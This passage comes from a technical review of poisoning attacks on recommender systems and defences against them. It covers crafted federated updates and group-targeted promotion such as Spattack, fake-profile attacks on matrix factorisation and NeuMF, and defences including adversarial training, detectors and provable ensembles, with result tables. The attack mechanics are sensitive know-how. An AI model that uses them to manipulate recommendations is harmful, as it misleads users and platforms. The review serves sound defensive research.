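where n is the number of simulated users, ŷ is the model's predicted probability of a click and q_t is the target's embedding. Following this gradient raises the target's score for the simulated users. A second version of the attack first adjusts each simulated user until the model predicts that this user would not click the target, so that the update concentrates on people who are hard to persuade.

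The target was the least popular film. With malicious devices equal to 0.5 per cent of users, or about 30, both versions put the film in almost every user's top five within a few rounds of training. The same number of devices making random fake clicks had no effect. The hit ratio counts only users who had not already interacted with the film. With 0.1 per cent, or about six devices, the results were as follows.

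| Simulated users | HR@5, highest | HR@5, final | HR@10, highest | HR@10, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4514 | 0.2302 | 0.9960 | 0.5900 |
| Adjusted to be hard to persuade | 1 | 0.5728 | 1 | 1 |

Rong and colleagues compared random fake clicks with crafted updates on the same model and data, using the same number of malicious devices. The nonlinear layers were present in both cases and therefore cannot explain the difference in effect, which comes from what the devices could send and how the attacker used it.

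### Promoting an item to one group

In *Spattack*, Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a chosen group without affecting everyone else, for example to advertise supplements to older people. They defined a group as the users who had interacted with every item on a short list. The malicious devices simulate two sets of users, one inside the group and one outside. They push the two sets' embeddings apart, then send updates that raise the target item's score for the simulated users inside the group and lower it for those outside.

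The attacked model was again NCF. Malicious devices made up 0.1 per cent of users on MovieLens-1M and 0.2 per cent on the smaller datasets. The table compares Spattack with the version of Rong and colleagues' attack that uses hard-to-persuade users. Its figures are percentages of users at the end of training.

| Dataset | Attack | HR@5, group | HR@5, others | HR@10, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
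| MovieLens-100K | Rong and colleagues | 100 | 13.90 | 72.94 |
| MovieLens-100K | Spattack | 100 | 6.31 | 38.40 |
| MovieLens-1M | Rong and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MovieLens-1M | Spattack | 100 | 3.82 | 12.28 |
| Steam | Rong and colleagues | 100 | 9.59 | 100 |
| Steam | Spattack | 100 | 6.28 | 57.72 |

Spattack reached everyone in the target group and fewer outsiders, but the groups were very small. On MovieLens-100K, the group had seven people, and the target item still appeared in the top five recommendations of about 59 people outside it. Spattack therefore reached a higher percentage of the group than of outsiders, but most of the people it reached were outsiders.

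Rong and colleagues' attack did better on MovieLens-1M in this test than in their own, where the final HR@5 was 0.5728 with the same share of malicious devices. Yan and colleagues trained with one sampled empty cell per click, while Rong and colleagues used four. With fewer zeros from real users, training would counteract the promotion less, although the two studies may also have used different targets.

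The server can also limit the influence of a few extreme updates by taking the median of the devices' updates instead of adding them up. This largely stopped Spattack on both MovieLens datasets, but it made recommendations less accurate. Yan and colleagues report that it no longer worked once malicious devices reached 1 per cent of users.

### Would a federated factor model be safer?

The random simulated users in Rong and colleagues' method would work poorly with a plain dot product. They all lie close to zero, and a user at exactly zero gives every item a score of 0, whatever the item's embedding. An item also cannot score highly with users who lie in opposite directions, because raising one user's score lowers the other's. If the target is at (0.5, 0), a user at (1, 0) scores it 0.5 and a user at (−1, 0) scores it −0.5.

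NCF concatenates the user and item vectors before the first layer, so the network can give the target item a high score for every user. This doesn't require nonlinearity, because a plain weighted sum of the entries in both vectors can do the same. A factor model with a separate constant for each item, like b_i in VBPR, can too. In federated training, that constant would be among the shared parameters, so a malicious device could try to raise it for every user at once.

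Even without such a constant, a factor model might not be safe. Training tends to draw users and popular items together, so real users' embeddings are not necessarily centred on zero. Every device receives the item embeddings, so an attacker could look for the region where popular items lie and move the target there. Yan and colleagues also tested a federated graph model on MovieLens-100K. Spattack put the target in the top five for 95 per cent of the group and 7 per cent of other users, about the same as with NCF. Neither study attacked a factor model. To isolate the effect of the network's weights, researchers could let malicious devices change only NCF's item embeddings, then compare the result with those of the full attack and an attack on a factor model that has item constants.

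## Whether the same defences protect both kinds of model

If nonlinear layers change how fake profiles affect a model, a defence that protects matrix factorisation might fail on NeuMF, or the other way round. A service can train the model to tolerate shifts in its embeddings, remove fake accounts from the data, or combine many models so that a limited number of fake accounts cannot affect them all. Nonlinearity seems most likely to matter for the first defence, because that defence works through the model's own scoring rule.

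### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where designers train a network on pictures with small changes chosen to mislead it. User and item identities can't be changed slightly, so He, He and colleagues (2018) changed the embeddings instead in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) credits them with the first such framework for recommendation.

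Their method, APR, extends BPR. With L_BPR for the BPR objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, training looks for the embeddings Θ that

minimise L_BPR(Θ) + λ L_BPR(Θ + Δ)

where Δ is the change that maximises L_BPR(Θ + Δ), subject to a limit of ε on the change to each embedding. Here λ sets the weight of the second term. For each triple of a user, a chosen item and another item, a training step has two parts:

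1. Move each of the three embeddings by ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The chosen item moves away from the user, the other item moves towards the user, and the user moves away from the chosen item and towards the other.
2. Adjust the original embeddings to lower the loss both with and without these changes.

Suppose a user is at (1, 0), a film they chose is at (0.6, 0) and another film is at (0.5, 0). The scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so the chosen film correctly ranks first. With ε = 0.1, the worst change puts the user at (0.9, 0), the chosen film at (0.5, 0) and the other film at (0.6, 0). The scores become 0.45 and 0.54, which reverses the order. Ordinary BPR would also widen the original gap, but APR would widen it more because its second term still includes this triple as an error.

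The single gradient step only approximates the worst change. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) defines stronger searches that take several steps.

He and colleagues first showed that BPR-MF needed such training. On Gowalla, random changes with ε = 0.4 reduced ranking accuracy by 1.6 per cent, while changes chosen using the gradient reduced it by 21.2 per cent. They measured accuracy by NDCG@100, which gives more credit when a user's held-out item is near the top of the list. They then compared matrix factorisation trained with BPR and with APR. The first two columns of figures show how far NDCG@100 fell when they applied the worst changes with ε = 0.5, the size they used in training. The other columns show NDCG@100 without any changes.

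| Dataset | Fall, BPR | Fall, APR | HR@100, BPR | HR@100, APR | HR@100, NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 22.1% | 4.7% | 0.1721 | 0.1885 | 0.1817 |
| Pinterest | 9.5% | 2.6% | 0.3403 | 0.3595 | 0.3526 |
| Gowalla | 26.3% | 2.9% | 0.5072 | 0.5763 | 0.5642 |

When the changes were four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 to 31 per cent with APR and by 56 to 78 per cent with BPR. Part of this advantage may arise because APR made the embeddings longer, and a change of fixed size matters less to a long embedding. He et al. point out that longer embeddings alone would not improve recommendations, but APR improved them by an average of 11.2 per cent over BPR. Matrix factorisation with APR also did slightly better than NeuMF with ordinary training.

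APR helped least when embeddings were short, so He and colleagues suggested that large models need it more. But they did not apply it to NeuMF, and none of their experiments included fake profiles.

### From small changes to fake accounts

Unlike the small embedding changes used in APR, a fake profile's effect isn't bounded by ε, because fake accounts can supply a large part of the clicks that determine an obscure item's embedding. The attacker also wants to promote one item, while APR trains the model to withstand changes that disturb the ranking of everything in the training data. APR could strengthen the attack, because that data already contains the fake clicks. When a training triple consists of a fake account, the target and some other item, APR trains the model to keep ranking the target above the other item even if the embeddings shift.

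The picture attacks described earlier show the risk of such mismatches. AMR trains against small changes to items' image features, but it was roughly three times as exposed as VBPR to a seller with inside knowledge who altered the picture itself.

The argument for APR is that fake profiles do damage by moving embeddings, so a model whose rankings survive such movements should suffer less. Zhang, Cao and colleagues set out to prove this in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024). *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) had argued that APR lacked a theory of why it helps even on unpoisoned data.

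### What the theory proves

Zhang and colleagues analyse a much simpler recommender with only one item, which each user either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). The users' embeddings u start scattered around r ū, where ū is a fixed average embedding, and the item's embedding v starts as the average of r u over all users. The model predicts that a user likes the item if u · v is positive. An attacker shifts v by adding fake users, whose embeddings can take any values up to a limit.

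The theorem compares two models that have had the same amount of ordinary training. One then gets another round of ordinary training, and the other gets a round of adversarial training. The adversarially trained model is less likely to give a real user a wrong prediction, with or without fake users in the data. The proof assumes that ε is not too large and that users' embeddings are tightly clustered compared with the length of ū.

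With η for the step size, the adversarial round changes a user's embedding to

u_new = (1 − ηλε / ‖u‖) u + η (1 + λ) r v

The first term shrinks the old embedding, and the second moves it towards an item the user likes or away from one the user dislikes. An ordinary round does not shrink the embedding and lacks the factor (1 + λ). Even if ε is 0, the adversarial model takes a step 1 + λ times as long, and in this simple setting a longer step alone lowers the error. Some of the proven advantage therefore comes from the longer step rather than from adversarial changes, and ordinary training with a larger step size would gain the same benefit.

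The formula also shows why Zhang and colleagues set the size of the change separately for each user. Take η = 0.1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Before the new evidence is added, an embedding of length 1 shrinks by 5 per cent and one of length 0.1 shrinks by half. An embedding of length 0.05 shrinks to zero, erasing everything that had been learned about that user. A single ε for all users must therefore be small enough for the shortest embeddings, although a larger value would work for longer ones. Within each user's limit, larger changes improve the bounds on how much the error falls. In a preliminary test of matrix factorisation on Gowalla, accuracy for each of five users rose as the change grew, then dropped sharply, with the peak at a different point for each user.

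Their method, PamaCF, gives user u the limit

ε_u = ρ σ((‖u‖ − m) / m)

where m is the average length of users' embeddings and ρ is the same for everyone. A user with an embedding of average length gets 0.5ρ, one with an embedding twice as long gets 0.73ρ, and one with an embedding close to zero gets 0.27ρ.

The proof does not cover a nonlinear score. The theorems concern the one-item model, and the extension to many items covers only the link between embedding length and the permitted change. Even that link requires a loss based on a dot product, for which the gradient with respect to a user's embedding is a multiple of the item's embedding. In NeuMF, the gradient also depends on the network's weights and on which ReLU units are inactive. The theory also addresses how often predictions are wrong for real users, not how many of them see a promoted item.

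### Results on factor and neural models

The experiments go further than the theory because they include NeuMF as well as matrix factorisation and LightGCN. Zhang and colleagues added fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of real users, or about 299 on Gowalla, to promote five unpopular items. The attacker did not know the victim model. The table gives HR@50 as users per thousand, averaged over the targets and five runs. Without an attack, the targets' hit ratios were zero. GraphRfi, the fraud-detection model from 2020, is included for comparison.

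| Victim | Defence | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | None | 1.48 | 1.20 | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| Matrix factorisation | APR | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.34 | 2.61 |
| Matrix factorisation | PamaCF | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Matrix factorisation | GraphRfi | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.74 | 2.06 |
| LightGCN | None | 2.34 | 6.39 | 2.31 | 7.18 |
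| LightGCN | APR | 0.89 | 3.32 | 1.90 | 6.55 |
| LightGCN | PamaCF | 0.53 | 1.94 | 1.16 | 3.36 |
| LightGCN | GraphRfi | 0.99 | 7.10 | 2.28 | 5.64 |
| NeuMF | None | 4.04 | 8.87 | 0.47 | 2.10 |
| NeuMF | APR | 0.94 | 4.77 | 0.46 | 4.26 |
| NeuMF | PamaCF | 0.74 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 1.86 |
| NeuMF | GraphRfi | 2.41 | 4.85 | 0.41 | 2.48 |

When neither model was defended, bandwagon profiles reached about seven times as many users on NeuMF as on matrix factorisation, while Huang and colleagues' profiles reached less than a quarter as many, even though their attack was designed for NeuMF. Both gaps are much larger than the spread over the five runs. In the UNAttack experiment on FilmTrust, NCF was likewise more exposed than BPR-MF to random profiles and less exposed to crafted ones at the larger attack sizes. These results are consistent with the idea that nonlinearity weakens crafted profiles without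 protecting against simple ones, but the undefended NeuMF was also the least accurate of the three models here.

PamaCF lowered the hit ratio in all twelve comparisons, so adversarial training can help against fake profiles on both linear and nonlinear models. On matrix factorisation, PamaCF cut the hit ratio by about half for the two simple attacks and by 90 and 68 per cent for the two optimised ones. On NeuMF, it cut the hit ratio by more than 80 per cent for the simple attacks but by only 32 and 11 per cent for the optimised ones, and those last two reductions are within the spread between runs.

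Huang and colleagues' attack had so little effect on NeuMF that a defence had little to remove, so the results do not establish that adversarial training protects a nonlinear score poorly against crafted profiles. LightGCN, which has no nonlinear layer, also benefited more from adversarial training against the simple attacks than against the optimised ones.

APR was much less reliable. It cut the hit ratio of Huang and colleagues' attack on matrix factorisation by 83 per cent, but slightly raised the hit ratios of the other three attacks. On NeuMF, it cut the hit ratio for random profiles by 77 per cent but roughly doubled it for Tang and colleagues' attack. On Yelp, however, APR helped matrix factorisation against all four attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial methods as stable across attacks. That description fits PamaCF better than APR, and it fits SharpCF, a variant of APR,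 least, because on Gowalla matrix factorisation was more exposed to every attack with SharpCF than with no defence.

The next table gives Recall@20 on unpoisoned Gowalla data, in per cent.

| Victim | None | APR | PamaCF | GraphRfi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 11.35 | 13.06 | 13.48 | 10.43 |
| LightGCN | 12.54 | 12.71 | 13.18 | 12.79 |
| NeuMF | 9.93 | 10.02 | 10.26 | 9.82 |

Neither form of adversarial training reduced accuracy in this test. Matrix factorisation gained the most, while NeuMF's gains were no larger than the spread between runs. However, the baseline for matrix factorisation is suspect. Its NDCG@20 rose from 7.16 per cent on unpoisoned data to 8.17 per cent after Huang and colleagues' fake profiles were added. Fake accounts should not improve recommendations by a seventh, so the undefended model may not have been equally well trained in every test. If so,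 some of the improvement credited to adversarial training would come from better fitting.

### Finding and removing fake profiles

A detector looks for accounts that do not behave like real people, so that the service can delete them before training or give their clicks less weight. If the detector does not use the recommender, it flags the same accounts whether the service trains matrix factorisation or a neural network. Nonlinearity then affects only how much harm the missed accounts do.

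Detectors need either an assumption about what attacks look like or labelled examples, and both can mislead. Huang and colleagues' detector missed almost a quarter of the fake accounts in their own attack and removed about an eighth of real users. For the experiments above, Zhang and colleagues trained GraphRfi on random profiles. It more than halved the hit ratio that random profiles achieved on LightGCN and cut it by 40 per cent on NeuMF, but did not reduce it on matrix factorisation. Against Tang and colleagues' attack, it helped LightGCN somewhat and did not help NeuMF. GraphRfi also reduced recall by 8 per cent on matrix factorisation but barely changed it on the other two models.

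Deleting unusual clicks instead of suspicious accounts can even help the attacker. One defence in the same study treats a click as noise and removes it if the user's and item's embeddings are dissimilar. With matrix factorisation, this defence raised the targets' hit ratio under every attack on Gowalla and Yelp. This is probably because training places fake accounts close to the target they all clicked, so the filter keeps their clicks and deletes real users' unusual ones.

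Recent detectors also use the items' text. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first pick out suspicious accounts with behavioural tests that need little computation, then use a language model to check whether the titles and descriptions of the items in each profile make sense together. They trained a small model for this task with rewards for good judgements, and report that it worked against six kinds of attack and generalised to attacks it had not seen.

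Such a detector should flag a profile with random fillers as incoherent. It may miss a fake profile that links the target to items with similar audiences, and it may flag a real person with varied tastes. The loss in accuracy depends on how many of these real people the service removes.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a softer defence, LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how suspicious each user seems and reduces the weight of suspicious users in training. LoRec was made for sequence models, but Zhang and colleagues tested its detector with matrix factorisation on MIND, a news-reading dataset. The detector halved the hit ratio of bandwagon profiles, from 1.69 to 0.83 users per thousand, but reduced that of Huang and colleagues' attack only from 0.23 to 0.19. Recall stayed at 1.20 per cent. PamaCF reduced the same two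 hit ratios to 0.16 and 0.00 without a language model.

Attackers can respond to detectors too. *Is there a bottom line for poisoning?* notes that attacks with few accounts and realistic behaviour are harder to detect. In 2026, *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* reported that profiles from a coordinated group of software agents made representative detectors less effective. Some researchers therefore combine defences. For deep recommenders, *A Dual Defense Design Against Data Poisoning Attacks* adds a penalty to the training loss to make the model less sensitive to fake ratings, along with a second defence based on a generative network. According to the paper, the penalty preserves the system's performance.

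### Provable guarantees

All these defences may fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. *PORE* (2023), by Jia, Liu and colleagues, instead limits the harm that a given number of fake accounts can do, whatever their profiles contain. The system draws many random samples of users, trains a separate recommender on each, and recommends the items that receive the most votes from these recommenders.

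The guarantee depends on the chance that a sample contains no fake accounts. If an attacker adds 60 fake accounts to the 6,040 real users in MovieLens-1M, a random sample of 50 users contains no fake accounts about 61 per cent of the time, and a sample of 200 about 14 per cent of the time. Smaller samples give the attacker less influence over the vote, but they also give each recommender less data, so a stronger guarantee may mean less accurate recommendations.

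For each real user, the method calculates a number r such that, with a chosen level of confidence, at least r of the N recommended items are ones the user wants. The idea is easier to see in a simpler voting scheme that Jia and colleagues use for comparison. For each item the user wants, this scheme finds the largest number of fake accounts that cannot vote the item off the list. If a user wants four items and these numbers are 3, 8, 12 and 20, at least two of the items stay on the list when there are ten fake accounts.

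This guarantee covers the quality of the list, not whether a particular item appears in it. If r is 3 and the list has ten places, an attack that promotes a single item and leaves most recommendations alone could still put that item in one of the other seven places without violating the guarantee.

The argument does not depend on how a recommender computes its scores, and Jia and colleagues say their method can make any existing recommender provably robust. However, they built their ensembles from an item-based method and BPR, not from neural networks. A neural version would need many separately trained networks. Its guarantee might also be weaker if the networks' recommendations differed more, because fake accounts can more easily overturn a close vote. How much they differed would depend on how stable the models are on small samples, and matrix factorisation can also be unstable on sparse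 data.

In federated training, the corresponding guarantee is that the model still converges when some devices send arbitrary updates. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) explains why this is hard to guarantee for recommenders. Only the devices that used an item send updates to its embedding, so the server often has few updates to combine for each item. If four honest devices and five malicious ones update an obscure film's embedding, the attacker controls even the median update, however many honest users the service has. In the paper's experiments, a few malicious devices stopped several federated recommenders from converging, including some with defences.
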